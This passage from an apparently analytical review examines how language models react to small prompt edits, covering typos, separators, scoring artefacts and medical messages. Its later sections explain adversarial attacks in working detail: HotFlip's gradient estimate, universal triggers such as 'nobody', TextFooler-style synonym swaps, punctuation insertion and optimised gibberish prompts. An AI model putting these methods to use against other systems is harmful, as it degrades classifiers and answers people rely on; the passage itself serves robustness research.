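These drops show that the models learned to use the form of the sentence, but this was partly a sensible response to the training data. The neutral wording doesn't specify the relation, so the sentence's form may be the only clue to it. When the 7-billion-parameter model saw "Catalonia" in the pattern for what kind of thing something is, it answered "province" instead of the expected "Spain". The researchers counted this as an error, although the answer fits the relation that the pattern expressed in training.

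Shaib and colleagues also argue that syntax can override meaning, because scores on the antonym prompts were nearly as high as on the synonym prompts. Their country example is a poor test of this, because "lack a detachment" roughly means "be attached".

In the paper's introduction, a model answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" But such answers were uncommon in the fine-tuning experiments, where no model scored above 0.28 on disfluent prompts, whether the part-of-speech pattern came from the right area or another. OLMo-2-7B Instruct scored slightly higher with the wrong area's pattern, so the word "Paris" is a more likely reason for such an answer than the pattern.

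The low disfluent scores also suggest that the models had not learned the abstract pattern separately from particular words. In the country examples, the synonym version keeps "is", "to have" and "a" from the training sentence, the antonym version keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with", and the disfluent version keeps only "to". The models may have recognised a few function tokens in familiar positions, although Shaib and colleagues did not test this by changing only those tokens.

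### Models that the researchers did not train

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the same dependence in four existing models. Using instructions from FlanV2, a public collection of training tasks, they asked the models whether tweets were positive, negative or neutral and whether one sentence followed from another.

They did not know which combinations of text and instruction the models had seen, so they treated a combination as familiar if the model answered it correctly with the original instruction, and as unfamiliar if it did not. The table gives accuracy after they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, first for familiar combinations and then for unfamiliar ones.

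| Model | Tweets | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.84 → 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.21 |

Most of the scores fell, but the sorting alone could have lowered them. If an instruction makes a model fail on a tweet, a version with a few synonyms will often make it fail too, whatever the reason. The samples also seem to have been small. Llama 4 Maverick's scores on tweets, over all the prompt types, are multiples of one sixth for familiar combinations and one ninth for the others, which fits as few as six and nine test prompts.

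Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these tasks, so Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative. They did not test reasoning models.

### From a correlation to dependence

Because researchers control the link between a planted token and the label, these experiments show that ordinary training can make a model depend on that token. They do not show how often this happens in unaltered data. Before altering their four datasets, Mateos Salles and colleagues found that almost no single token came close to predicting the label, so the links they planted were much stronger than the accidental ones.

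A planted correlation doesn't always do harm. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters to write answers, and planted a cue in 10% or 90% of the training examples. In one experiment on school maths problems, only the correct solutions contained a particular word, such as "the" or "in". Accuracy on the maths tasks mostly stayed about the same or rose slightly when the cue became more common. Performance on other tasks did fall, especially when nearly all the correct answers in training were "no answer". Because the cues were in the answers rather than the questions, the experiment mainly tests what models learn to write. There was also no comparison without a cue.

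The instructions a model sees during training can also affect how much it depends on a few tokens. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained to rate reviews using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating. Its accuracy then fell on reviews where this link was reversed. Telling the model during training to rely on ambiance prevented most of that loss, while naming an unrelated concept helped much less.

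Even a strong correlation between a token and a label in natural data need not make a model depend on that token. In MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high if it contains "never". In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether models use such cues. They had a language model rewrite sentence pairs to remove the cue while keeping the correct label, then measured how much the probability of the label associated with the cue fell.

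Of ten candidate cues in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar model, on six. On film review sentiment, the same procedure found no cues that the models relied on. Rewriting a sentence to remove one cue often removed others too, so some of the effect credited to one cue may come from another. Still, the two models came to depend on different cues after training on the same sentence pairs, so a list of correlations in a dataset can't show which of them a particular model relies on.

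Researchers know even less about deployed chat models. Companies rarely publish the full training data, so outsiders can't list the correlations in it. These models also learn mainly by predicting the next token, and because that task has many thousands of possible answers, it is harder to say which correlations are spurious. Mateos Salles and colleagues studied classification for that reason, and left open whether a single planted token would have a similar effect on text generation.

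## How often small ordinary edits change the output

Anyone who can use a deployed model can edit a prompt and count how often the answer changes. Published results range from almost no effect to the loss of more than half of a model's correct answers. Some of that variation comes from how researchers score the answers.

### The character between worked examples

Test prompts often contain a few solved questions before the real one, to show the model what an answer should look like. Su and colleagues changed only the character that separated these examples, trying a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols on three tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge and a set of commonsense questions. The table gives their results from September 2025, with scores in percent and ranges (best minus worst) in percentage points.

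| Model | Best on MMLU | Worst on MMLU | MMLU range | ARC range | Commonsense range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.99 (line break) | 33.68 (&) | 18.31 | 5.81 | 29.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.16 (!) | 30.79 (?) | 29.37 | 10.49 | 16.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.02 (!) | 41.53 (#) | 23.49 | 1.80 | 5.08 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.23 (!) | 64.18 (closing bracket) | 16.05 | 2.56 | 39.97 |
| GPT-4o | 78.59 (@) | 32.97 (?) | 45.63 | Not tested | Not tested |

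The published range for Qwen on MMLU is slightly too small. The full results include a score of 40.05 with "$", which makes the range 24.97.

Each range depends on only two of the 30 results. On the commonsense questions, Gemma scored 65.03 with "?" and between 79.03 and 81.41 with every other separator. GPT-4o scored 32.97 with "?" and 48.89 with ":", but at least 61 with the other 28. Two separators picked at random would usually differ by much less than the range.

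Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust, but their results are mixed. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a smaller range than the 8-billion-parameter one on MMLU and ARC, and a larger range on the commonsense questions. Greater size did not remove the problem, but one pair of models is too few to establish a trend.

Earlier work found even larger gaps. According to Su and colleagues, Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that formatting changes could move accuracy by up to 76 points, the most extreme result across a set of tasks.

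Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU score across all 30 separators by 14.2 points, from 49.7% to 63.9%. The two Llama models gained just under 3 points each. They gained more than 25 points on the commonsense questions, but the whole introductory sentence was new there, so naming the separator may not explain the entire gain.

A higher average doesn't necessarily mean lower sensitivity. When the prompt named the separator, Qwen's range on MMLU fell to 15.70 points, but Llama-3.1-8B's was still 17.50. On the commonsense questions, Llama-3.1-8B's range grew from 29.07 to 46.36 points.

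To investigate why separators matter, Su and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of keys and values and asked for the value of one key. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the separator. They also used ablation, as in leave-one-out, to measure how much the output depended on the correct key. This measure, which they call an "attention score" although it isn't an attention weight, was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces. But a model has to use the correct key to answer correctly, so this doesn't explain why line breaks helped.

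Even a small model can be fairly insensitive to the separator. After ordinary fine-tuning on a public set of instructions and responses, Llama-3.2-3B's MMLU score varied by only 1.15 points across separators. Fine-tuning with randomly varied separators instead gave a range of 2.24 points and slightly lower scores. Su and colleagues give no results for this model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning made it robust.

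### Wrong answers and unrecognised answers

A model can score low because it chose the wrong answer or because it gave the right one in a form the scoring program didn't recognise. Su and colleagues don't separate the two causes. To score GPT-4o, they used a program that searched each response for a letter from A to D, either at the start or after a word such as "answer". They had already replaced one search pattern because it misread the responses, and they don't report how many responses the new one missed. The 45.63-point range could therefore come from wrong answers, unrecognised answers or both.

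For the open models, the program apparently compared the probabilities of the answer options, so it could not misread a written answer. This method can still get a model's answer wrong. If the model is about to write "The answer is B", the letters A to D all have low probabilities as the first token, and the most probable of them may not be B.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks, using 12 templates with different instructions and answer formats for each question. They scored each response twice, first with the usual automatic methods and then by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether it matched the correct answer.

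With automatic scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but 12 scores with so small a standard deviation can't differ by more than about 2 points.)

The ranking of the four open models on ARC also became more stable. The average correlation between rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On a mathematics test whose automatic scorer recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation for all seven models was already 0.96.

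These results cast doubt on whether the delimiter figures measure wrong answers. Su and colleagues reported average ARC scores of 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 60.9% for Gemma-2-9B. Using the judge, Hua and colleagues measured 82.6% and 90.3% for the same models. The prompts also differed, so scoring may not account for the whole gap. Rescoring the delimiter responses with a judge would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from wrong answers.

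Hua and colleagues left the questions unchanged, so their results don't cover typos. Rigid answer matching also can't explain every failure. In *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Sarker, Downing and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs from formulas and judged the programs by what they computed. In one prompt, they asked for x, where x = a^b. When they added b to both sides of the equation, GPT-4o's program set x to a^b + b, which is wrong regardless of format.

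Across all the tests, 54.05% of the rewritten formulas led to a correct program, compared with 74.42% when a separate step simplified the formulas first. A model might have failed some of these tasks even with the original formula, so the 20-point gain is better evidence than the 54.05% figure that the form of the equation mattered. However, few people would write such roundabout formulas by accident.

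### Typos in recent models

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested language models on yes/no questions, two kinds of commonsense questions and school maths problems. They replaced one character in 10% of the words with a neighbouring one on the keyboard, or swapped two adjacent characters. The table gives average accuracy over the four tests.

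| Model | No typos | Neighbouring key | Swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

GPT-5.4's losses were larger with reasoning on than with it off. But Zhu and colleagues tested the OpenAI models on a subset of 100 examples, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

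Filler such as "um" or "you know" had almost no effect on the open models. On the maths problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% with the original text, 84.0% with filler and 56.9% with swapped characters. Adding words with little meaning apparently does much less harm than misspelling words the model needs.

Some edits to maths problems change the correct answer, so models are sometimes marked wrong for solving the edited problem correctly. For example, swapping the digits of 16 gives 61, but responses are still scored against the original answer. Among the maths problems that four open models had originally solved, swaps produced a wrong answer 77% of the time if they hit a number and 33% of the time if they didn't. The 33% figure is better evidence of brittleness because those swaps left the numbers unchanged.

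The location of a typo also matters. Zhu and colleagues tested this on maths problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Swapping characters in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while swapping them in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked more carefully that their edits preserved the questions. Human annotators and a language model examined samples, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. The table gives the loss in percentage points from the worst edit of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

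| Model | Edits to words | Characters added around the prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 5.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 0.00 |

The edits to words include typos, extra spaces and the deletion of common function words. The added characters are spaces, quotation marks and line breaks. Added characters lowered the two commercial models' scores only slightly, but edits to words lowered them about as much as the open models' scores. Since the table shows the worst edit of each type, a typical edit lowered scores less. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2%.

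Written reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but only slightly more robust. Typos, extra spaces and deleted function words lowered its score by an average of 2.79 points without reasoning and 2.38 points with it.

Similar models can differ widely in their response to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on sorting short user requests by purpose. Among the 28 with reasonable accuracy, typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 6.9 to 26 points for the others. Removing punctuation had a negligible effect. The study used 500 requests and one random set of typos, so another set could give a different ranking.

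No published test of typos or separators appears to cover the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 models. The results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that these newer models may also be affected, but don't show by how much.

### Separating real flips from sampling noise

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time it runs, so an answer that changes after an edit might have changed without it. Researchers can measure this noise by running the original prompt twice and comparing the answers.

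*JudgeSense* (2026), a test of models that grade other models' work, uses this correction:

effect of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two runs of the same wording

In a hypothetical example, two wordings of a prompt produce the same answer on 88% of questions, while two runs of the same wording agree on 92%. Changing the wording therefore lowers agreement by 4 percentage points. Without the repeated run, a researcher would attribute all 12 points of disagreement to the wording.

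Correcting for run-to-run noise can change which model looks more sensitive. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), models judged 198 items with different sets of labelled examples in the prompt. Changing the examples altered 14.4% of GPT-5.4's answers and 6.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Repeating the same prompt altered nearly as many of GPT-5.4's answers but far fewer of Claude's. Subtracting this noise leaves about 2 to 3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and about 5 for Claude.

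Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the system choose the most probable token each time, reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reran a judge model at temperature zero with the same prompt and got the same outcome label 96.7% of the time in one comparison and 93.3% in another. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.95 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Rewording the prompt lowered it to 0.68, so most of that disagreement came from the rewording rather than from noise.

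To check whether an edit caused a flip on a single question, a researcher has to run both versions repeatedly. Suppose a model answers "Wind" in 19 of 20 runs with the original question and in 3 of 20 with a typo. The typo almost certainly made a difference. If the counts were 12 and 9, the difference could easily be due to chance. Such checks matter most for striking examples, because a researcher who searches thousands of answers for flips will also find some that happened by chance.

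### Why average accuracy can stay level

Accuracy changes only by the difference between the answers an edit spoils and the answers it corrects:

change in accuracy = share changed from wrong to right − share changed from right to wrong

Suppose an edit to 1,000 questions makes 60 right answers wrong, corrects 55 wrong ones and replaces 25 wrong answers with other wrong answers. Accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, but the flip rate, the share of all answers that changed, is 14%.

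In Hua and colleagues' study, people read the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions, and on the other 27% at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Hua and colleagues nonetheless conclude that templates have minimal impact. For Gemma-2-9B, the share of questions where correctness changed was 48% on GPQA and 14% on ARC, where the model's average accuracy hardly moved. Twelve templates give more chances for a change than one edit does, so these shares are not comparable with an ordinary flip rate.

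Romanou and colleagues measure this instability by splitting the variance of right and wrong answers into two parts. If p is the share of edited versions of a question that the model answers correctly, then:

total variance = variance of p between questions + average of p(1 − p)

Two models that are both 80% accurate can differ completely on this measure. If one answers the same 80% of questions correctly in every version, p is 1 or 0 for each question, so the last term is zero. If the other answers 80% of each question's versions correctly, p is always 0.8 and the last term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is the entire variance.

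In Romanou and colleagues' results, the last term made up about half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They ran each version only once, so these shares include some sampling noise.

Other averages can also hide flips. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) changed the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. When a Llama model reasoned before answering, a measure of how much its accuracy varied across positions fell from 5.56 to 0.81. But reordering the options still changed 53.25% of its answers, compared with 54.74% without reasoning. The model's position bias had mostly disappeared, but its answers to individual questions were barely more consistent.

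A flip rate doesn't show whether the changes helped or hurt accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), one type of edit changed about 19.5% of the answers of both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen and 8 for GPT. The paper's explanation is that Qwen switched more often between wrong answers, but Qwen may instead have corrected more wrong answers. Finding out which happened would require separate counts of each kind of change.

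### Typos and spaces in medical messages

The direction of a change matters especially in medical advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited patients' messages without changing the medical facts. They tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. They recorded from each response whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinic or receive a resource such as a lab test.

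They sampled every response three times and subtracted the changes that occurred when the message stayed the same. The table gives the remaining change in advice, in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Edit | Manage at home | Visit a clinic | Receive a resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.01 | 3.14 | 0.88 |
| Extra spaces | 6.40 | 0.94 | 0.29 (not significant) |
| Colourful language | 12.93 | 5.42 | 6.88 |

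Typos increased switches towards advice to manage at home by only 0.96 percentage points, which could be chance, and extra spaces increased them by 3.55 points. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the effect as a 7 to 9% increase in advice to manage at home, but the 7.01-point figure for typos includes changes in both directions.

Overall accuracy on the three questions did not change, but some harmful errors became more common. With extra spaces, the models wrongly switched to advising home care in an additional 3.09% of the cases clinicians had assessed. In a separate task, the models diagnosed patients from written case descriptions, and their accuracy fell by 7.0 points with typos and 8.7 points with extra spaces.

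*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 36 medical students, whom it calls clinicians. It reports that changes to gender and style affected the models' advice more than the students'. It did not test typos or spaces. Its measure, mutual information, shows how well the advice on the original message predicts the advice on the edited one. This favours the students. A model that says "no" 99% of the time can score at most 0.08 bits, even if no edit changes its answer, while someone who says "yes" half the time can score up to 1 bit. The models almost never recommended managing at home, so their low scores don't prove that they were less stable.

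*Compared to What?* (2026) retested the same edits on two models with a stricter comparison. Uncertain and colourful language changed the answers more than repeated sampling did on all three questions for both models. But some of the effects that exceeded sampling noise were no larger than those of a harmless paraphrase. In those cases, the models were sensitive to rewording, but the tests give no evidence that they responded specifically to the patient's gender or tone.

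## Edits chosen by search to do the most damage

People make typos and add stray separators by accident, but an attacker can search for the edit that does the most harm. Researchers call this an adversarial attack. The edits these searches find suggest where a model is most sensitive and whether function tokens are its weak points.

### The estimate behind HotFlip

A 100-token text and a 50,000-token vocabulary allow about 5 million single-token swaps, and testing each one would take a separate run of the model. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effect of every swap from one forward and one backward pass.

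The estimate concerns the loss L, which rises as the probability of the correct answer falls. HotFlip represents each position in the text as a vector x with one entry for every item in the vocabulary. The entry for the current item is 1 and all the others are 0. Swapping item a for item b lowers the entry for a from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for b from 0 to 1. If the loss changed at a steady rate, it would change by:

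ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

The model uses x to look up an embedding, so raising the entry for any item v adds a multiple of its embedding e_v. By the chain rule, ∂L/∂x_v = e_v · g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, the same kind of gradient that attribution methods use. The estimate then becomes:

ΔL ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses this form to pick swaps that make a model's written reasoning less useful for training other models.

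Suppose, for example, that embeddings have two dimensions, (u, v), and the loss near the current token is L = 1 + u + 2v − v². The current token's embedding is (1, 0), where the gradient is (1, 2).

| Replacement | Embedding | Difference from current token | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | (1.5, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.86 |
| Second candidate | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 |

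The estimate is nearly right for the first candidate, which is close to the current token. It is much higher for the second, but that swap leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss rises and then falls again between the two embeddings. Real embeddings are often far apart, so such errors are likely. The estimate also fails under saturation, when the gradient is zero. The estimated change is then zero for every replacement, even if some would flip the answer.

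Adding up the estimates for several swaps doesn't account for how the swaps interact. HotFlip therefore recalculates the gradient after each swap and uses beam search, which keeps several promising edited texts at every step.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on an older type of network that processed news articles one character at a time and sorted them into four topics. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction from "World" (57% confidence) to "Science/Technology" (95%). When the search could edit up to 10% of the characters, it made the model misclassify more than 90% of articles, even when a wrong answer counted only if its confidence was at least 90%. People's median accuracy was only 1.78 percentage points lower on the edited articles than on the originals.

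Swapping whole words was much harder. For a film review classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they excluded stop words because replacing these often breaks the grammar. With one or two swaps, they fooled the model on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. The high success rate on characters therefore came from misspellings, which gave the network words it had never seen. The word test can't show how sensitive the classifier was to function words, because the search could not change them.

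### One trigger for every text

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the same estimate to find words that cause errors when added to any text. They averaged the gradient over a batch of texts and looked for swaps that lowered the loss for a chosen wrong label.

For a film review classifier, the search began with "the" repeated three times and ended with "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these words in front of positive reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and a single word could lower it to 46%. The search replaced function words with content words, but this is weak evidence that content words have more influence, because the vocabulary contains far more of them.

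One task asks models whether a second sentence follows from a first. On pairs where the second sentence originally followed, adding "nobody" to the front of it lowered the accuracy of three models from about 90% to 0.5% or less, including one model that the search had not used. One of the three labelled 99.43% of the edited pairs as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to a spurious correlation between "nobody" and contradictions in the training data.

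Part of the effect may be reasonable, since a sentence that followed from another may no longer do so once "nobody" is added to the front. On pairs that were already contradictions, the best triggers lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. The film review result is better evidence of brittleness, because the word "zoning" gives no reason to think a reviewer disliked a film.

### Ranking words and replacing them with synonyms

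An attacker without the model's weights can't calculate gradients but can still rank words by removing them. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the steps of a widely used attack of this kind, TextFooler:

1. Rank the words by their leave-one-out scores for the correct label.
2. For each important word, find candidate replacements with similar embeddings.
3. Replace words in order of importance until the prediction changes.

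With a better ranking, the attack should need fewer replacements.

Such replacements can look harmless. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), one attack on a BERT news classifier replaced "Congress" with "Senate" and "final" with "ultimate". The Senate is only one chamber of Congress, so the first swap changes a fact. Success rates vary widely with the type of text. Against one target model, the attack in *PivotAttack* (2026) succeeded on 12.9% of Yelp reviews while changing 1.6% of the words, and on 51.5% of short film reviews while changing 6.0%.

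In *Subtle Shifts, Significant Threats*, Moreno-Muñoz, Ureña-López and Martínez-Cámara (2025) combined attribution methods with small language models (1 to 9 billion parameters) to attack three older classifiers, BERT, DistilRoBERTa and XLNet. They used LIME, a Shapley method or a gradient library to find the most important words, then used a language model to suggest a synonym for each word in its context. LIME gave the best balance between changing many labels and changing few words.

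To separate the effects of the two steps, the researchers also replaced two random words with synonyms, and replaced the important words with random words. The table shows the share of texts whose label changed.

| Texts and synonym model | Important words, synonyms | Two random words, synonyms | Important words, random replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Gemma-2-9B | 9.0% | 5.4% | 37.8% |
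| Dialogue, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2% | 5.4% | 25.0% |
| Film reviews, Gemma-2-9B | 15.3% | 4.0% | 48.9% |
| Film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 3.9% | 63.5% |

Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues don't give the average number of words changed, but they report a second score that falls as more words change. That score implies that the attack replaced about a fifth of the words, or roughly three per text. The control replaced only two. On dialogue, the attack changed less than twice as many labels as the control, so the extra word may explain much of its advantage. On film reviews, it changed about four times as many, which is better evidence that LIME and the other methods found words that mattered.

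Some of the synonyms also changed the meaning. In a published example of a successful attack, "not infrequently breathtaking" became "not occasionally stunning", which turns frequent praise into something close to its opposite, so the classifier may have been right to change its label. The problem is worse in the last column of the table, where replacing "breathtaking" with a random word can remove the reviewer's judgement altogether.

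### Different replacements at the same positions

An attack can do more damage than random edits because it chooses better places, better replacements or both. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, held the places constant:

1. They took 300 passages from Wikipedia and picked 5% or 30% of the token positions at random.
2. At each position, they used the HotFlip estimate to shortlist 50 replacements, ran the model with each one, and kept the replacement with the highest loss if it was higher than before.
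3. Wherever the attack had made a swap, the control put in a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary.

The control edited the same positions as the attack, so the two texts differ only in the replacements. Otherwise, the attack might have edited a "not" where the control edited an "a", and the position alone could have explained the difference in damage. A control that edited every position would also have made more changes than the attack, which skipped positions where no candidate raised the loss.

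The table gives the result for the attack, then the result for random swaps. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Divergence is the edit distance between the model's continuations of the original and edited texts, scaled from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Model | Loss, 5% of tokens | Loss, 30% | Divergence, 5% | Divergence, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38; 4.81 | 11.03; 8.52 | 0.25; 0.18 | 0.64; 0.57 |
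| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07; 4.54 | 9.87; 8.41 | 0.25; 0.18 | 0.63; 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03; 4.38 | 10.68; 8.35 | 0.24; 0.18 | 0.61; 0.58 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89; 4.29 | 10.34; 8.29 | 0.24; 0.18 | 0.62; 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81; 4.22 | 10.09; 8.87 | 0.26; 0.18 | 0.63; 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48; 3.92 | 9.80; 8.61 | 0.24; 0.18 | 0.62; 0.57 |

In every case, the attack raised the loss more than random swaps did, by 0.53 to 0.65 more at 5% and by 1.19 to 2.51 more at 30%. For the smallest GPT-2, the difference at 5% was 0.57, which means that the model gave the typical next token a probability about 1.8 times lower than it did after random swaps.

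But random swaps alone caused most of the increase in loss. GPT-2's loss on the original text was 3.92. With 5% of tokens swapped, random swaps raised it by 0.89 and the attack raised it by 1.46. The differences in divergence were also small, between 0.03 and 0.08. The loss may exaggerate the attack's effect, because it appears to include the model's predictions of the swapped tokens. An attack can raise the loss by choosing a token that is very unlikely in its position, even if the rest of the text becomes no harder to predict.

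The gradient accounts for only part of the attack's lead over random swaps. When Chan and colleagues tried only the gradient's top-ranked candidate at each position, GPT-2's loss at 30% was 8.91, compared with 8.52 for random swaps. With 50 candidates, it was 11.03. Most of the gain therefore came from trying many replacements and keeping the most damaging one, whereas the control tried only one random token per position. The attack may also have skipped more positions when it had a single candidate, which would understate the value of the gradient's top choice. Comparing the attack with the most damaging of 50 random tokens would show how much the gradient adds.

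The experiment shows that the choice of replacement matters, but it gives no evidence about which kinds of token are most sensitive to edits, because the researchers picked the positions at random.

### Punctuation marks inserted into words

In *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems*, Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023) attacked models by inserting punctuation. Their main attack ranks words as TextFooler does, by how much deleting each one changes the model's prediction. It then tries a mark such as a hyphen or an apostrophe at each position inside the top-ranked word, keeps the most harmful version, and moves on to the next word until the label changes.

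By inserting hyphens and apostrophes into words, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 83.8% to 17.4%. It changed 18.3% of the words and needed about 75 queries per review. In one negative review, changing only "without" to "withou't" made the predicted label positive. TextFooler changed a similar share of words and lowered accuracy further, to 9.4%, but needed about 119 queries per review.

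The attack inserts punctuation marks inside words, which makes the tokenizer split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. It never changes the existing punctuation, so its results don't show that BERT relies on punctuation. The attack also skips stop words, so most of its targets are content words. One exception is the preposition "without", which the stop-word list evidently missed.

Two of the study's other results support this explanation. First, inserting the letters "a" to "m" instead of punctuation did nearly as much damage. Full stops lowered accuracy by 4.6 to 8.2 points more than the letters did, and hyphens by between 3.2 points more and 0.4 points less. Second, BERT hardly needed punctuation to classify the reviews, even though a few misplaced marks could ruin its predictions. When Formento and colleagues removed all punctuation, its accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, or 0.6 points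 after further training on text without punctuation.

The place where the full stop was inserted within a word also mattered. Accuracy fell to 36.2% when the attack chose a random place in each chosen word, and to 18.4% when it searched for the most damaging place. Some ways of splitting a word apparently mislead the model much more than others.

### The tokens in optimised prompts

A search can also build a whole prompt from scratch. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, searched for strings of tokens that make a model continue in the same way as an ordinary prompt. At each step, the search uses gradients to shortlist replacements, runs the model on them and keeps the best. The resulting prompts look like gibberish. For a small model trained on children's stories, the search matched "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass."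 with a prompt that began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ended "glanced dancers."

Melamed and colleagues then removed one token at a time from prompts to the story model and 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, and measured how much each model's continuations changed. One token usually had far more influence than the rest. In the base models, which had no further training for chat, this top token was most often a punctuation mark. In the chat versions it was most often a noun, and nouns were also the most common type among lower-ranked tokens in all the models.

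The punctuation marks usually came at the end of the prompt, the position from which the model predicts, so the large effect of removing them may be due to their position rather than to a dependence on punctuation. Removing the last token should have a large effect whatever it is, and Melamed and colleagues also point to the final position as a likely reason. Removing a final full stop also changes the task, because the model may now have to finish the sentence about Tom instead of starting a new one. They found the same pattern in the ordinary prompts, where removing the full stop after "grass" scored 14.80 and removing "Tom" scored 7.65. A fairer test would compare punctuation marks with nouns at the same distance from the end.

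Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, had already found that the last token behaved differently from the others. They studied 208 optimised ten-token prompts, each of which made Pythia-6.9B produce an exact target text. They deleted tokens one by one for as long as the output stayed the same. About three-quarters of the prompts could lose at least one token, and those lost 2.6 on average. The last token could almost never be removed, and almost any replacement for it ruined the output.

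Elsewhere in the prompt, non-linguistic tokens (punctuation marks, digits, code fragments and unusual characters) appear to have mattered less than words. They made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of those that remained, which implies that about 31% of them were removable, compared with 14% of the more word-like tokens. They were also easier to replace. When Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 common tokens in each position, the median non-linguistic token had 73.5 substitutes that left the output unchanged, while the median word-like token had 9.

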